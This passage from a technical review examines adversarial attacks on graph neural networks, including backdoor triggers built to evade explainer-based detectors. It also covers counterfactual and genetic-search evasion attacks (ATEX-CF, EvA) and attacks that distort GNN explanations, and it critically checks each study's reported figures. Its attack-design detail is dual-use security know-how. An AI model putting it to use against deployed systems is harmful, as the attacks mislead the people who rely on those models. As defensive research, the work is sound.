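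The attack in the last row of the table is designed to do this. A separate network proposes new edges, and the attacker trains it to favor edges that GNNExplainer gives little weight once they are in the graph. The attacker also retrains a surrogate on the poisoned data between rounds. XGBD scored 0.61 against random triggers on random nodes, but only 0.39 against these edges. The score of the method with seven measures fell from 0.79 to 0.72. The attack's success rate was 61%, compared with 66% for random triggers, so hiding from the explainer seems to have reduced the success rate only slightly.

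Some defences remove only suspicious edges. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *E-SAGE*, found that malicious and ordinary edges had clearly different importance scores, and they use those scores to prune edges step by step. Pruning edges cannot remove a trigger that consists only of feature values. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) reports that RIGBD, a leading defence against subgraph triggers, failed against SPEAR, an attack that changes only node features. The paper proposes checking whether a node's features fit those of its neighbours, which should work for both kinds of trigger. Xu, Abad and Picek also put their triggers in node features. The detection rates for XGBD and the seven measures come from changes to graph structure, so those rates may not apply to the attacks in which unimportant positions worked best.

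## Comparisons with counterfactual and gradient-free search

An attacker who follows a saliency map relies on a ranking made for another purpose. The alternative is to search directly for a change that alters the prediction. Research on explanations has its own version of that search, the counterfactual explanation. For a rejected loan, it would be the smallest change to the applicant's record that would have made the model approve the loan. For a target node $v$ in a graph, the explainer looks for the smallest set of edge flips $\Delta$ with

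$$f(A\oplus\Delta,\,X)_v \neq f(A,X)_v, \qquad |\Delta|\le\kappa$$

where $f$ gives the predicted class, $\oplus$ flips the chosen entries of the adjacency matrix and $\kappa$ is the budget.

The same formula describes an evasion attack on one node, but the two fields usually solve it differently. Most counterfactual explainers only delete edges, and their designers want the altered graph to look realistic. Attackers mostly add edges and care about realism only to avoid detection. An explainer may also start from a wrong prediction and find a change that corrects it.

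A method that only makes deletions will find no counterfactual for some targets, however long it searches. In the earlier example of a target with three neighbours, no set of deletions changed the prediction, but adding a single edge to the distant node $d$ did.

### One optimisation for explaining, correcting and attacking

Sun and colleagues treat explanation and attack as the same problem with different objectives. Let $S^-$ mark the existing edges to remove and $S^+$ the absent edges to add, with values between 0 and 1, so that the altered graph is $A' = A - S^- + S^+$. The method uses gradients to solve

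$$\max_{S^-,\,S^+}\; R(A') + \lambda_1\sum_{i,j}S^-_{ij} - \lambda_2\sum_{i,j}S^+_{ij}$$

and then converts the fractions into whole edges. The choice of $R$ determines the purpose. In Preserve mode, $R$ rewards a high probability for the original prediction, and if additions are also forbidden the problem becomes GNNExplainer's. In Promote mode, $R$ is the lead of the correct labels over all others. In Attack mode it is the lead of the strongest wrong label over the strongest correct one,

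$$R(A') = \min\left\{\max_{t\notin\Omega}p_t(A') - \max_{c\in\Omega}p_c(A'),\;\kappa\right\}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of correct labels and $\kappa$ is now a cap on the lead, set to 0.2 in the attack experiments. Once a wrong label leads by that much, a larger lead brings no further reward.

The $\lambda_1$ term rewards removing edges, which makes sense for an explanation that should end up as a small subgraph. It is an odd choice for an attack, because an attack should change as little as possible. Once the lead reaches its cap, the optimiser can still raise its score by deleting edges unrelated to the mistake. Sun and colleagues then keep at most the top five removals and five additions, and some of those removals may be included only because they didn't harm the attack.

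The main experiment uses MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with labeled objects. The graph has a node for each type of object and an edge where one object often appears together with another. On 5,500 images, the original model's mean average precision, which measures how well it ranks the correct labels, was 83.0%. Promote mode raised it to 90.4% with up to five additions, and Attack mode lowered it to 25.2%. In one image of a person on a motorcycle, the attack added an edge from "wine glass" to "motorcycle", removed one from "handbag" to "person", and made "wine glass" the top prediction.

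These are large effects, but the graph describes relations between labels and is used for every image. Anyone who can edit it therefore has access to part of the classifier, which is much more power than a fraudster has by adding a few connections. The experiment also doesn't compare the attack with another attack or with random edits, so it doesn't show whether ten well-chosen changes were necessary to do this much damage.

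Sun and colleagues compare Preserve mode with other explainers on synthetic graphs with known patterns. On a tree with small grids attached, their method recovered the grids with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for a gradient map and 0.88 for GNNExplainer. Their general method therefore explains almost as well as the specialised GNNExplainer, but the test doesn't measure how well either one guides attacks.

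In a third experiment, adding relatively few edges changed a model's overall behaviour only slightly. On Pokec, a Slovak social network, a GCN predicted users' professions less reliably for people from one group of regions than from another. Adding 1,000 edges between the groups reduced the gap in the true positive rate from 0.103 to 0.093. Adding 5,000 reduced it to 0.052 but also lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 67.6%.

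### Adding an attacker's candidates

*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weakness of explainers that only delete edges. It gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant has an income above 5 and more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 and three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting connections would only move her further from approval, while adding one would get the loan approved.

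There are many possible edge additions, so ATEX-CF takes its candidates from GOttack, an attack published in 2025. GOttack sorts nodes by their role in small patterns of edges, such as the centre of a star, and proposes links from the target to nodes in roles that tend to cause mistakes. For deletions, ATEX-CF considers every edge within L + 1 steps of the target, where L is the number of GNN layers, without first narrowing them down with a saliency map.

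Each candidate edge then gets a value $M_e$ between −1 and 1, which starts at 0. If it rises above 0.5, ATEX-CF adds the edge, and if it falls below −0.5, ATEX-CF deletes it. At most $\kappa$ edits with the largest values count. Gradient descent adjusts the values to minimise

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2\,|\Delta| + \lambda_3\left(\alpha_d\sum_i\frac{|d'_i-d_i|}{1+d_i} + \alpha_c\sum_i|c'_i-c_i|\right)$$

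The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ pushes the target away from its original class and becomes zero once the prediction changes. The term $|\Delta|$, the number of edits, keeps the explanation short. The bracket penalises implausible changes. In it, $d_i$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$, $c_i$ is the share of pairs of those neighbours that are linked, and a prime marks the value after the edits. Finally, ATEX-CF tries undoing the edits one by one, starting with the least important, and drops any that aren't needed to change the prediction.

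This search still depends on a gradient map. Until some $M_e$ passes its threshold, the graph does not change, so the prediction loss gives the same gradients at every step. Apart from the effect of the two penalties, the first edit will be the candidate with the strongest gradient in the useful direction. ATEX-CF differs from a simple gradient attack mainly in that it uses a shortlist, updates the gradients after an edit, and checks that each edit is needed.

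### Deleting what an explainer ranks highest

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also turned GNNExplainer and PGExplainer into attacks. They deleted the highest-ranked edges one at a time until the prediction changed or they had deleted five. Few other experiments test so directly whether an explanation mask shows where a prediction is vulnerable.

The table gives the percentage of target nodes for which a GCN's predicted class changed. BA-Shapes is the random graph with attached "houses" described earlier, Tree-Cycles is a tree with attached rings, and Loan is a synthetic network of applicants like Alice. In Chameleon, linked nodes usually belong to different classes. Ogbn-arxiv is a citation network of 169,343 papers.

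| Method | Allowed edits | Cora | Chameleon | Ogbn-arxiv | Loan | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | deletions | 22 | 1 | 33 | 16 | 65 | 53 |
| PGExplainer | deletions | 14 | 1 | 26 | 10 | 73 | 41 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | deletions | 49 | 39 | 45 | 45 | 64 | 49 |
| C2Explainer | both | 61 | 9 | 88 | 0 | 59 | 74 |
| Nettack | both | 53 | 51 | 86 | 34 | 64 | 58 |
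| GOttack | both | 53 | 52 | 85 | 35 | 63 | 18 |
| ATEX-CF | both | 72 | 84 | 90 | 68 | 83 | 58 |

CF-GNNExplainer is a natural comparison for GNNExplainer because both use gradients to adjust a mask over existing edges, need the model's weights, and could delete up to five edges here. They differ in their objective, since GNNExplainer looks for edges that are enough to keep the prediction and CF-GNNExplainer looks for edges whose removal changes it. On Cora, CF-GNNExplainer changed more than twice as many predictions as GNNExplainer, and on Chameleon GNNExplainer changed almost none.

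On BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles the two did about equally well. In those graphs a label depends on one particular pattern, and removing any edge of a house destroys the house, so the edges that explain the label are also necessary for it. A Cora paper typically has several neighbours on its own topic, any one of which is enough to support its label. Explanations are therefore most useful to an attacker on the synthetic graphs that researchers usually use to test explainers.

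The predicted probabilities show the same pattern. On Cora, deleting GNNExplainer's top edges lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.02 on average, and deleting PGExplainer's top edges did not lower it at all. CF-GNNExplainer's deletions lowered it by 0.11. Zhang and colleagues did not delete random edges for comparison, but a ranking can't do much better than chance if deleting its top edges barely lowers the probability.

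### How far ATEX-CF beats the attacks

ATEX-CF changed the most predictions on five of the six datasets. The exception was Tree-Cycles, where it changed 58% and C2Explainer, a counterfactual explainer that can also add edges, changed 74%. However, C2Explainer used 3.1 edits on average, while ATEX-CF used 1.3. ATEX-CF also did best on the loan data with a graph attention network and a graph transformer, but it changed only 47% and 44% of their predictions.

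The comparison of edit counts with Nettack and GOttack is less fair. Zhang and colleagues made both attacks use all five edits on every target, even if the first had already changed the prediction, while ATEX-CF stopped early and then removed unnecessary edits. Its average of 1.6 edits on Cora therefore doesn't show that it finds smaller attacks. Removing unnecessary edits from Nettack's results in the same way would have shown whether ATEX-CF's attacks are smaller.

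The same rule probably explains the attacks' low plausibility scores. The score is

$$2\left(1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the plausibility penalty that ATEX-CF itself minimises. Suppose a target with three neighbours gains a link to a node with nine. With the default weights and no change in clustering, $L = 1.5\,(1/4+1/10) = 0.525$ and the score is 0.74. Five such links give $L = 2.625$ and a score of 0.14. On Cora, ATEX-CF scored 0.75 and Nettack 0.13, which is about what the number of edits alone would produce.

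The share of changed predictions is a better basis for comparison, because every method was limited to five edits. However, some of ATEX-CF's lead may come from optimising its edits on the victim model itself, whereas Nettack selects its edits using a simplified model. Zhang and colleagues also left out attacks that use a gradient map or integrated gradients over both additions and deletions, which would be the most relevant comparisons for a study of saliency.

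The rate counts any change from the model's original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, so a changed prediction is not always a mistake. In a separate test on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals for 54 of 280 correctly classified papers and 76 of 220 misclassified ones. The overall rate of 26% is well below the 49% in the table, so the settings or the targets must have differed.

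### What additions contribute

The most informative experiment in *ATEX-CF* makes additions more expensive. Zhang and colleagues replaced the limit on edits with

$$C\,|\Delta^+| + |\Delta^-| \le \kappa$$

where $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the added and deleted edges and $C$ is the price of an addition. On Cora with $\kappa=5$, ATEX-CF changed 69% of predictions when additions and deletions cost the same. At a price of 5, the budget pays for either one addition or five deletions, and the rate fell to 53%. At a price of 6, only deletions were possible and the rate was 43%.

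Raising the budget did not help a search limited to deletions. With 10 or 20 deletions allowed, the rate was 42%. Five deletions often remove all of a Cora paper's links, and deleting links farther away does little.

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, which assumes that a node's score for its class is the sum of a contribution from its own features and one from each neighbour, and that all the neighbours support the class. If the node's own contribution plus that of its weakest neighbour is positive, deleting all but one of its links can't change the prediction. If every available new link lowers the score by at least $\gamma$, an attacker can change the prediction with at most $\lceil m/\gamma\rceil$ additions, where $m$ is the current score. For example, if the score is 3.5 and each new link subtracts 2, the attacker needs two additions. The argument leaves out the averaging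 in a GCN, which makes each further addition count for less.

They claim more broadly that the edges an attack adds closely resemble a counterfactual explanation of the graph before the attack. The proof assumes both are the edges with the largest gradients, so the resemblance follows from the assumption. The supporting experiment runs GNNExplainer on the graph after the attack, when the added edges already exist, so it can't show that an explanation made beforehand would have included them.

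### Search without gradients

Every method discussed so far uses gradients, if only to adjust a mask. Akhondzadeh and colleagues asked how much damage an attacker could do without gradients. Their attack, EvA, is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions by combining and randomly altering the best ones.

Each candidate is a list of edge flips whose length equals the budget. With a budget of three, one candidate might flip the node pairs numbered 4, 17 and 52, and another those numbered 9, 23 and 80. EvA starts with 1,024 random lists, applies each to the graph and measures the model's accuracy on the attacked nodes. It then picks two lists at random, keeps the more damaging one as a parent, and chooses a second parent the same way. If the parents were the two lists above, taking the first entry from one and the rest from the other would give 4, 23 and 80. EvA also replaces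 about 1% of the entries with random flips and repeats the process 500 times.

Most random flips would be useless because they change edges far from any attacked node. EvA therefore requires one end of each new edge to be an attacked node that the model still classifies correctly. The other end can be any node.

The comparison is with PRBCD, a gradient attack from 2021 that Akhondzadeh and colleagues regard as the best earlier method. It lets edges take fractional values and follows the gradient of a loss based on the classification margin. To save memory, it works on one random block of possible edges at a time, here 500,000 of about 3.9 million on Cora-ML. After 500 rounds, it keeps the best block and improves it for another 100, then samples whole edges using the fractional values as probabilities.

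Both are evasion attacks. The GCN trains without access to the test nodes, because a model that had seen the whole clean graph could resist an attack by memorizing that graph. The budget is a percentage of the edges at the test nodes. The table shows the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML in per cent, averaged over five splits of the data. Its accuracy before the attack was 81.1%. In the last two columns, the attack may not increase any node's number of edges by more than half. LRBCD is the version of PRBCD for this constraint.

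| Budget | PRBCD | EvA | LRBCD, with degree limit | EvA, with degree limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 73.2 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 69.8 |
| 5% | 66.5 | 53.0 | 71.1 | 60.2 |
| 10% | 58.5 | 42.0 | 64.4 | 56.1 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 37.7 | 60.1 | 54.2 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 35.4 | 57.4 | 52.9 |

A 5% budget allows roughly 80 flips for 281 test papers. With that budget, EvA caused about 79 extra mistakes, or about one per flip, while PRBCD caused about 41. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that EvA beat the best previous attack by about 11% on average across all their experiments, which fits the gaps in this table if they mean percentage points.

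With the degree limit, EvA's advantage at a 10% budget shrinks from 16.5 points to 8.3. It reverses on PubMed, where accuracy at a 15% budget with the limit was 61.0% after EvA and 56.8% after LRBCD, although the paper describes EvA as consistently better.

The gap also nearly disappears when the GCN trains on the whole graph, as it did in most older studies. At budgets of 15% and 20% on Cora-ML, the three attacks in that comparison left accuracies within about two points of each other. The 11% figure therefore doesn't measure how far the gradient attacks described in earlier sections fell short, especially since many of them altered the graph before training.

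### Why the gradient attack misses some changes

A genetic search can do much worse than gradients if its objective is poor, so the mismatches between gradients and real flips described earlier are the simplest explanation but probably not a complete one. With cross-entropy as the objective and random mutations, the search left the GCN at 78.9% accuracy with a 5% budget, compared with 66.5% for PRBCD. Switching the objective to accuracy lowered the GCN's accuracy to 54.0%, and the better mutations lowered it by only one more percentage point.

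This agrees with the results of Peng and Xu, whose gradient attack got most of its advantage from the choice of loss. But the loss can't explain the whole gap here, because a genetic search with a margin-based loss performed nearly as well as one that used accuracy, and PRBCD already uses a margin-based loss.

The attacks also target different nodes. At a 10% budget, both made most of their changes to nodes with few links, but EvA made more changes than PRBCD to well-connected nodes and to those that the model classified confidently. This may be partly because PRBCD's loss passes the margin through tanh, whose slope is 1 at a margin of 0 but only 0.01 at a margin of 3. A confidently classified node therefore contributes almost no gradient, even if changing two or three edges would flip its prediction.

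Tests on single nodes support the idea that combinations of edge flips matter. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attacked each test node with up to 10 flips. PRBCD did better when only one flip was allowed, while EvA did better with two or more. On Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes at every number of flips, while EvA failed on only 2.

EvA is weak with a single flip, probably because combining two one-edge lists produces nothing new and a 1% mutation rate changes only about ten of the 1,024 lists in each round. For one flip, trying every possible link of the target takes fewer runs than three rounds of EvA.

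### The cost of searching

With its usual settings, EvA evaluates 1,024 altered graphs in each of 500 rounds, or 512,000 in total. PRBCD runs 600 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass. Their running times differ much less than these counts, because EvA can join many altered graphs into one large graph and evaluate them together. On PubMed, the two attacks did about equally well in under a minute. EvA continued to improve with more time and memory, while PRBCD hardly improved.

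The number of queries matters more for an attacker without access to the model. EvA doesn't need the model's weights, but a service that answered one query per second would take almost six days to answer 512,000 queries. The service would also have to accept whole altered graphs, and the attacker would need the labels of the attacked nodes or have to trust the model's original predictions. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that so many runs may be unrealistic.

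An attacker without access to the weights can also estimate the gradients from how the output responds to small changes. Mu and others did this in 2021, using only predicted classes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues argue that such a method can at best match PRBCD, which uses the exact gradients, and that it doesn't scale to graphs with even a few thousand nodes. They also report that attacks based only on the graph's structure, such as a node's number of links or centrality, are weaker than PRBCD.

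Larger graphs are harder to search at random. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, plain EvA reduced accuracy to 66.9% and PRBCD reduced it to 66.3%. Splitting the test nodes into groups and attacking them one group at a time let EvA reduce accuracy to 61.1%. The same change made PRBCD considerably stronger, though still weaker than EvA, so the earlier version of the gradient attack was much weaker than it could have been, for reasons unrelated to gradients.

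Akhondzadeh and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker who controls 1,000 random papers and targets 1,500 others. With a 1% budget, accuracy was 59.3% after EvA and 64.9% after PRBCD. With a 5% budget, the figures were 53.9% and 54.7%. When the attacker has a limited choice of edges and a fairly large budget, a gradient-based attack seems to be nearly as effective as the search.

Attackers can't use gradients for some objectives unless they design a differentiable substitute. One such objective is to reduce the share of nodes with a robustness certificate, which guarantees that no attack up to a certain size can change a node's prediction. EvA reduced this share while the model's accuracy stayed the same, so an owner who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

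### Shortlists and worst cases

The comparison of PRBCD with EvA is the best-controlled one between gradients and search, because both attacks had the same models, targets and budgets, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues measured their running times. But PRBCD recomputes its gradients 600 times, whereas an explanation is normally a single map of the original graph. An attacker who used such a map to rank all flips once and worked down the list would probably fall further behind EvA.

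A gradient attack is therefore a poor measure of how vulnerable a model is. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained a GCN to withstand PRBCD and then attacked it with a 10% budget. Its accuracy was 64.1% under PRBCD and 49.1% under EvA. Someone relying on PRBCD alone would have overestimated the model's worst-case accuracy by at least 15 points, and perhaps more, because EvA isn't guaranteed to find the worst attack either.

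A list of candidate edges can be useful even if it is incomplete. With candidate links from GOttack, ATEX-CF changed 69% of predictions on Cora, and with links from Nettack it changed 67%. When Zhang and colleagues used random links instead, it changed 46%, only 3 percentage points more than with deletions alone. The choice of candidates clearly matters, but neither GOttack's list nor Nettack's came from a saliency map. None of these studies tried the obvious test of using a shortlist of the absent edges with the strongest gradients.

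A target in Cora-ML has 2,809 possible edges to flip, and there are about 3.7 billion ways to choose three of them. If a gradient map narrows the choice to 50, only 19,600 combinations remain, and an attacker can try them all on the real model in far fewer runs than EvA needs. The map then only has to include the right edges in its top 50, in any order. The attack would still miss any edge whose effect appears only in combination with others or once a hidden unit switches on. Akhondzadeh and colleagues suggest combining gradients with evolutionary search, which could recover some of these edges by occasionally trying flips from outside the list.

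## Tests of explanations as a means of detecting tampering

An explanation mask is a poor guide for an attacker who wants to add edges because it contains only edges that already exist. A defender has an easier task, since the attacker's edges are already in the graph by the time a prediction looks suspicious, and the explainer scores them along with the rest. If an added edge caused the wrong prediction, the explanation of that prediction should include it.

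In the earlier example of a target with three neighbours, linking the target to node $d$ lowered the margin from 1 to −0.2. The edge to $d$ is the strongest evidence for the wrong class, so a good explanation should include it. Removing that edge restores the correct prediction.

If the attacker links the target to two nodes like $d$, the margin falls to −1. Either edge alone produces the wrong class, so an explainer that penalizes large masks may return only one of them. An inspector who deleted that edge would still get a wrong prediction, with a margin of −0.2. An explainer also cannot highlight an edge that the attacker deleted.

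### Looking for added edges

Fan and colleagues tested this kind of inspection on Cora and Citeseer. They grouped papers by number of edges, chose 40 at random from each group, and used Nettack to add to each paper up to as many edges as it already had. The model stayed fixed, and about 95% of the attacks succeeded. GNNExplainer then ranked the edges around each target, and the researchers checked where the added edges appeared among the top 15.

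They measured this with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score from research on search engines that gives more credit for items near the top of a list. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the edge in place $i$ is an added one and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be the number of added edges (at most 15). Then

$$\mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{15}\frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}}{\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}}$$

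The denominator is the best possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. GNNExplainer did best on papers with few links, where it scored about 0.4. If there is only one added edge, that score means the explainer ranked it fourth or fifth. If there are two, it could mean that the explainer ranked one second and missed the other, or ranked them sixth and eighth.

Fan and colleagues call this detection performance quite high, but it should be compared with simpler ways of ranking the edges. Suppose a target paper has two genuine links and two added ones, and there are 30 edges within two steps of it. A random ranking of the 30 edges would score 0.24 on average, so GNNExplainer seems to do better than chance. However, all the added edges in this experiment touch the target, so an inspector could score 0.79 on average without an explainer by listing the target's own four links first, in random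 order.

That simple rule works only if the attacker adds edges directly to the target. It would find nothing if the attacker changed links elsewhere in the neighbourhood, and in that case an explainer might be useful. Fan and colleagues did not test such attacks. They also did not compare the explainer with ranking edges by how few words the linked papers share, although Wu and colleagues' similarity defence had already shown that many of Nettack's edges can be detected from word overlap.

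A second experiment shows more clearly what GNNExplainer detects by comparing several attacks on 40 targets in each of three networks. The third network, ACM, has 3,025 papers, with links between those that share an author. One attack links the target to random papers of the desired wrong class. In the table, success is the percentage of targets that the model misclassified.

| Attack | Citeseer, success | Citeseer, NDCG | Cora, success | Cora, NDCG | ACM, success | ACM, NDCG |
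|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links to the desired class | 56 | 0.39 | 63 | 0.34 | 64 | 0.37 |
| Nettack | 99 | 0.38 | 100 | 0.36 | 98 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 100 | 0.47 | 100 | 0.43 | 100 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 92 | 0.40 | 90 | 0.38 | 99 | 0.41 |

With GNNExplainer, Nettack's edges and random edges have almost the same scores on Citeseer and Cora, although the random edges failed to change the prediction for 44% and 37% of the targets, respectively. If GNNExplainer ranked edges by the damage they do, Nettack's edges should rank well above random ones. Edges chosen with plain gradients ranked somewhat higher on those two networks, but not on ACM. An edge's position next to the target may therefore affect its rank about as much as its effect on the prediction does.

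PGExplainer separated harmful edges from harmless ones more clearly than GNNExplainer did. On Citeseer, its NDCG was 0.23 for Nettack's edges and 0.15 for random links. But it found fewer edges overall. Its top 15 included 41% of Nettack's edges, compared with 66% for GNNExplainer.

Even with GNNExplainer, the inspector has to look through many genuine edges, partly because the attacker added only a few edges to each target. On average, the top 15 edges included about 1.5 of Nettack's on Citeseer and 1.9 on Cora.

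The experiments also cover only attacked papers, so they do not measure how often an inspector would mistake a genuine edge at an untouched paper for tampering. An explainer returns a list of important edges for every prediction, so an inspector first needs some reason to suspect a particular paper. The backdoor detectors described earlier have the same problem. Fan and colleagues also found that an attacker who expects this kind of inspection can choose edges that fool the model and are harder to find in the explanation.

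### Tracing the changes and repairing the graph

Finding a suspicious edge is useful if removing it corrects the prediction. Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *GISExplainer* with an explainer that builds a connected subgraph one edge at a time. It scores each candidate edge by how groups of edges act together, counting both those that support the prediction and those that oppose it.

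The researchers attacked ten papers from the test sets of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with Nettack and with RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning to choose edges. They then explained the model's predictions and treated the explanatory subgraph as the part that the attacker had changed. They removed the suspected changes using a separate rule based on local smoothness, which presumably means that linked nodes should be similar. Finally, they ran the model on the repaired graph.

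Xian and colleagues report that the repair improved accuracy and take this as evidence that the explanations are credible. With ten targets, a single corrected prediction raises accuracy by 10 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The smoothness rule may also account for most of the improvement, since the similarity rule of Wu and colleagues repaired many attacked predictions without using an explanation to select edges. Measuring the explainer's contribution would require applying the smoothness rule to all the edges around the target and comparing the results. An explanation could still reduce the harm to genuine edges by limiting the repair to a small area, but that benefit would have to be measured separately.

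The explainer is also slow. Xian and colleagues give an average time of 3,154 seconds for Cora in a test on five nodes. An explanation takes about 50 minutes if that average is for one node, or about 10 minutes if it is for all five. The similarity rule takes a few seconds for the whole graph. An inspector could use GISExplainer to check a handful of suspicious predictions, but not to search a large network for attacks.

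### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

An inspector also needs to know whether a slightly different graph would have produced much the same explanation. In *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) looked for small changes to a graph that keep the model's prediction correct but produce a very different explanation.

Their attacker knows the loss function that the explainer minimises and the edges it returned, but not their scores or the explainer's internal settings. The attacker may not delete the edges in the original explanation, because that would change the explanation trivially. The altered graph also has to pass a stricter version of Nettack's test on the degree distribution. If $E_S$ is the set of edges in the original explanation and $\tilde{E}_S$ the set in the new one, the measure of success is

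$$\frac{|E_S\setminus\tilde{E}_S|}{|E_S|}$$

which is the share of the original explanation that has disappeared. It is 0 if the explanation is the same and 1 if no edge remains.

The table gives this share as a percentage for the MUTAG molecules described earlier and for a network of products that Amazon customers buy together. The explanations contain 10 edges on MUTAG, where the attacker may change 2 edges, and 25 on the product network, where the attacker may change 10. GSAT is an explainer that learns a partly random mask over the edges. The "next-ranked" attack deletes the highest-scoring edges outside the explanation.

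| Explainer | MUTAG, random changes | MUTAG, next-ranked | MUTAG, best attack | Products, random changes | Products, next-ranked | Products, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 34.6 | 42.4 | 64.8 | 21.1 | 17.6 | 42.2 |
| PGExplainer | 44.7 | 55.6 | 64.8 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| GSAT | 26.1 | 26.5 | 69.9 | 11.9 | 8.1 | 31.9 |

The largest effect is for GSAT on MUTAG, where two changes replaced about seven of the ten edges in the explanation. At most two of the replacements can be edges that the attacker added. The other five or so were already in the graph, but the explainer had ranked them lower.

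Random changes also had a large effect on MUTAG. Two of them replaced more than four of PGExplainer's ten edges, so a map can change a lot even if nobody is trying to mislead the explainer. Some of this change may come from the explainers themselves, since PGExplainer and GSAT learn with random sampling. Running each explainer twice on the same unaltered graph would show how much. The GNNExplainer results suggest that sampling does not explain all of the change, because GNNExplainer starts from a fixed mask and still lost a third of its edges under random changes.

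The attack works less well when the attacker doesn't know the explainer's loss function. With a guessed loss, it replaced between 42.5% and 49.0% of the edges on MUTAG. Li, Pang and colleagues describe this version as better than both baselines, but for PGExplainer on MUTAG, the baseline that deletes the next-ranked edges replaced more (55.6%).

The instability also affects gradient maps. On MUTAG, the changes planned against the other explainers replaced 53.5% of the top edges in a gradient map, compared with 17.7% for random changes. On a collection of Reddit discussions, the figures were 55.3% and 13.3%. This matters for attackers as well as inspectors, because most attacks use gradient maps.

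During its search, the method discards any altered graph on which the prediction becomes wrong. This happened at most 4.2% of the time on MUTAG and never on Reddit. Flipping the edges that most affected the explanation therefore seldom changed the predicted class, which shows that an edge can have a large effect on an importance map without determining the class. The result does not show that these edges are less likely than others to change the prediction, because they were chosen to change the explanation, and two flips may be too few to overturn a confident prediction.

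Li, Pang and colleagues give an example of how an unstable explanation could mislead an inspector. Suppose a model correctly identifies a malicious social network user who has added connections to several ordinary people. If the explainer attributes the prediction to those connections, the inspector may flag the ordinary people as malicious too. The model's prediction is still correct, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the problem.

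### Explanations with a known answer

A change in an explanation is easier to judge if the correct explanation is known. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, by Li, Geisler and colleagues, uses artificial graphs in which a small pattern determines each node's label. Their attack, GXAttack, has full access to the model and to PGExplainer.

They score an explanation by comparing the top 25% of edges with the edges of the true pattern. Let $TP$ be the number of pattern edges in the explanation, $FP$ the number of other edges in it and $FN$ the number of pattern edges it misses. The accuracy of the explanation is

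$$\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

On a graph of 299 nodes, GXAttack changed an average of 5.6 edges per target. PGExplainer's accuracy fell from 0.641 to 0.375, while only 0.2% of the predicted labels changed. Flipping 15 random edges lowered the accuracy only to 0.638, but this is a weak comparison because most random flips across the whole graph would be too far from the target to affect its explanation.

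Rewiring 16 random edges near the target lowered the accuracy far more than GXAttack did, to 0.045, while about 80% of the labels stayed the same. Li, Geisler and colleagues don't count this as a successful attack because too many labels changed. But since four fifths of the nodes kept their labels, the accuracy must have been close to zero for most of those nodes too.

The drop may be so large partly because the rewiring destroys part of the pattern itself. An explainer cannot include a deleted edge, but the score still compares the explainer's output with the original pattern. GXAttack could have the same problem because, unlike the attack of Li, Pang and colleagues, it has no rule against deleting the edges that explain the prediction.

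For example, suppose a graph has 40 edges, 10 of which belong to the pattern. A perfect explanation contains those 10 and scores 1. If an attacker deletes four of the pattern edges, 36 edges remain and the top 25% contains 9. An explainer that still finds all six surviving pattern edges scores only $6/(6+3+4)\approx 0.46$, even though the attack has not made its ranking less accurate.

Li, Geisler and colleagues also tested other explainers on the graphs altered to fool PGExplainer, including one that picks edges at random, which no attack can mislead. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack on two of the graphs. GradCAM combines a model's internal representations with gradients.

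| Explainer | 299 nodes, before | 299 nodes, after | Fall | 489 nodes, before | 489 nodes, after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.648 | 0.347 | 46% | 0.450 | 0.285 | 37% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.711 | 0.397 | 44% | 0.483 | 0.283 | 41% |
| GradCAM | 0.708 | 0.397 | 44% | 0.455 | 0.278 | 39% |
| SubgraphX | 0.532 | 0.375 | 30% | 0.394 | 0.312 | 21% |
| Random choice of edges | 0.170 | 0.096 | 44% | 0.128 | 0.100 | 22% |

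On the smaller graph, the random explainer lost about the same share of its accuracy as PGExplainer, GNNExplainer and GradCAM. Over all six graphs, the random explainer lost 29% on average and PGExplainer lost 36%. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from changes to the graph that make the original pattern harder for any method to recover. The results come from a single run, and on the larger graph most of the real explainers did lose more than the random one. But the results don't support the conclusion that GXAttack alone cut the quality of the explanations almost in half.

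How much an attack appears to disturb an explanation also depends on the measure. Li, Geisler and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare PGExplainer's masks before and after the changes. It is 1 if two masks give edges the same relative scores. On the smaller graph, it was 0.975 after GXAttack and 0.945 after random flips. By this measure, the masks were very stable in both cases and GXAttack disturbed them less than random flips did, while the accuracy scores show the reverse. They conclude that the two measures are not necessarily related. This is one of their reasons for avoiding real data, where nobody knows the correct explanation.

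Looking only at the labels also understates how much the predictions changed. On the smaller graph, the probability of the original class changed by an average of 0.14 under GXAttack and 0.009 under random flips. A node can keep its label while its margin shrinks, and the edges that would change its label may then be different. So some of the change in the explanations could reflect a real change in the model's behaviour.

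### Several valid explanations

A prediction can also have more than one good explanation. A molecule may contain two chemical groups, either of which is enough for the model to predict that the molecule causes mutations. If an explainer returns one group before a small change and the other afterwards, both explanations are valid.

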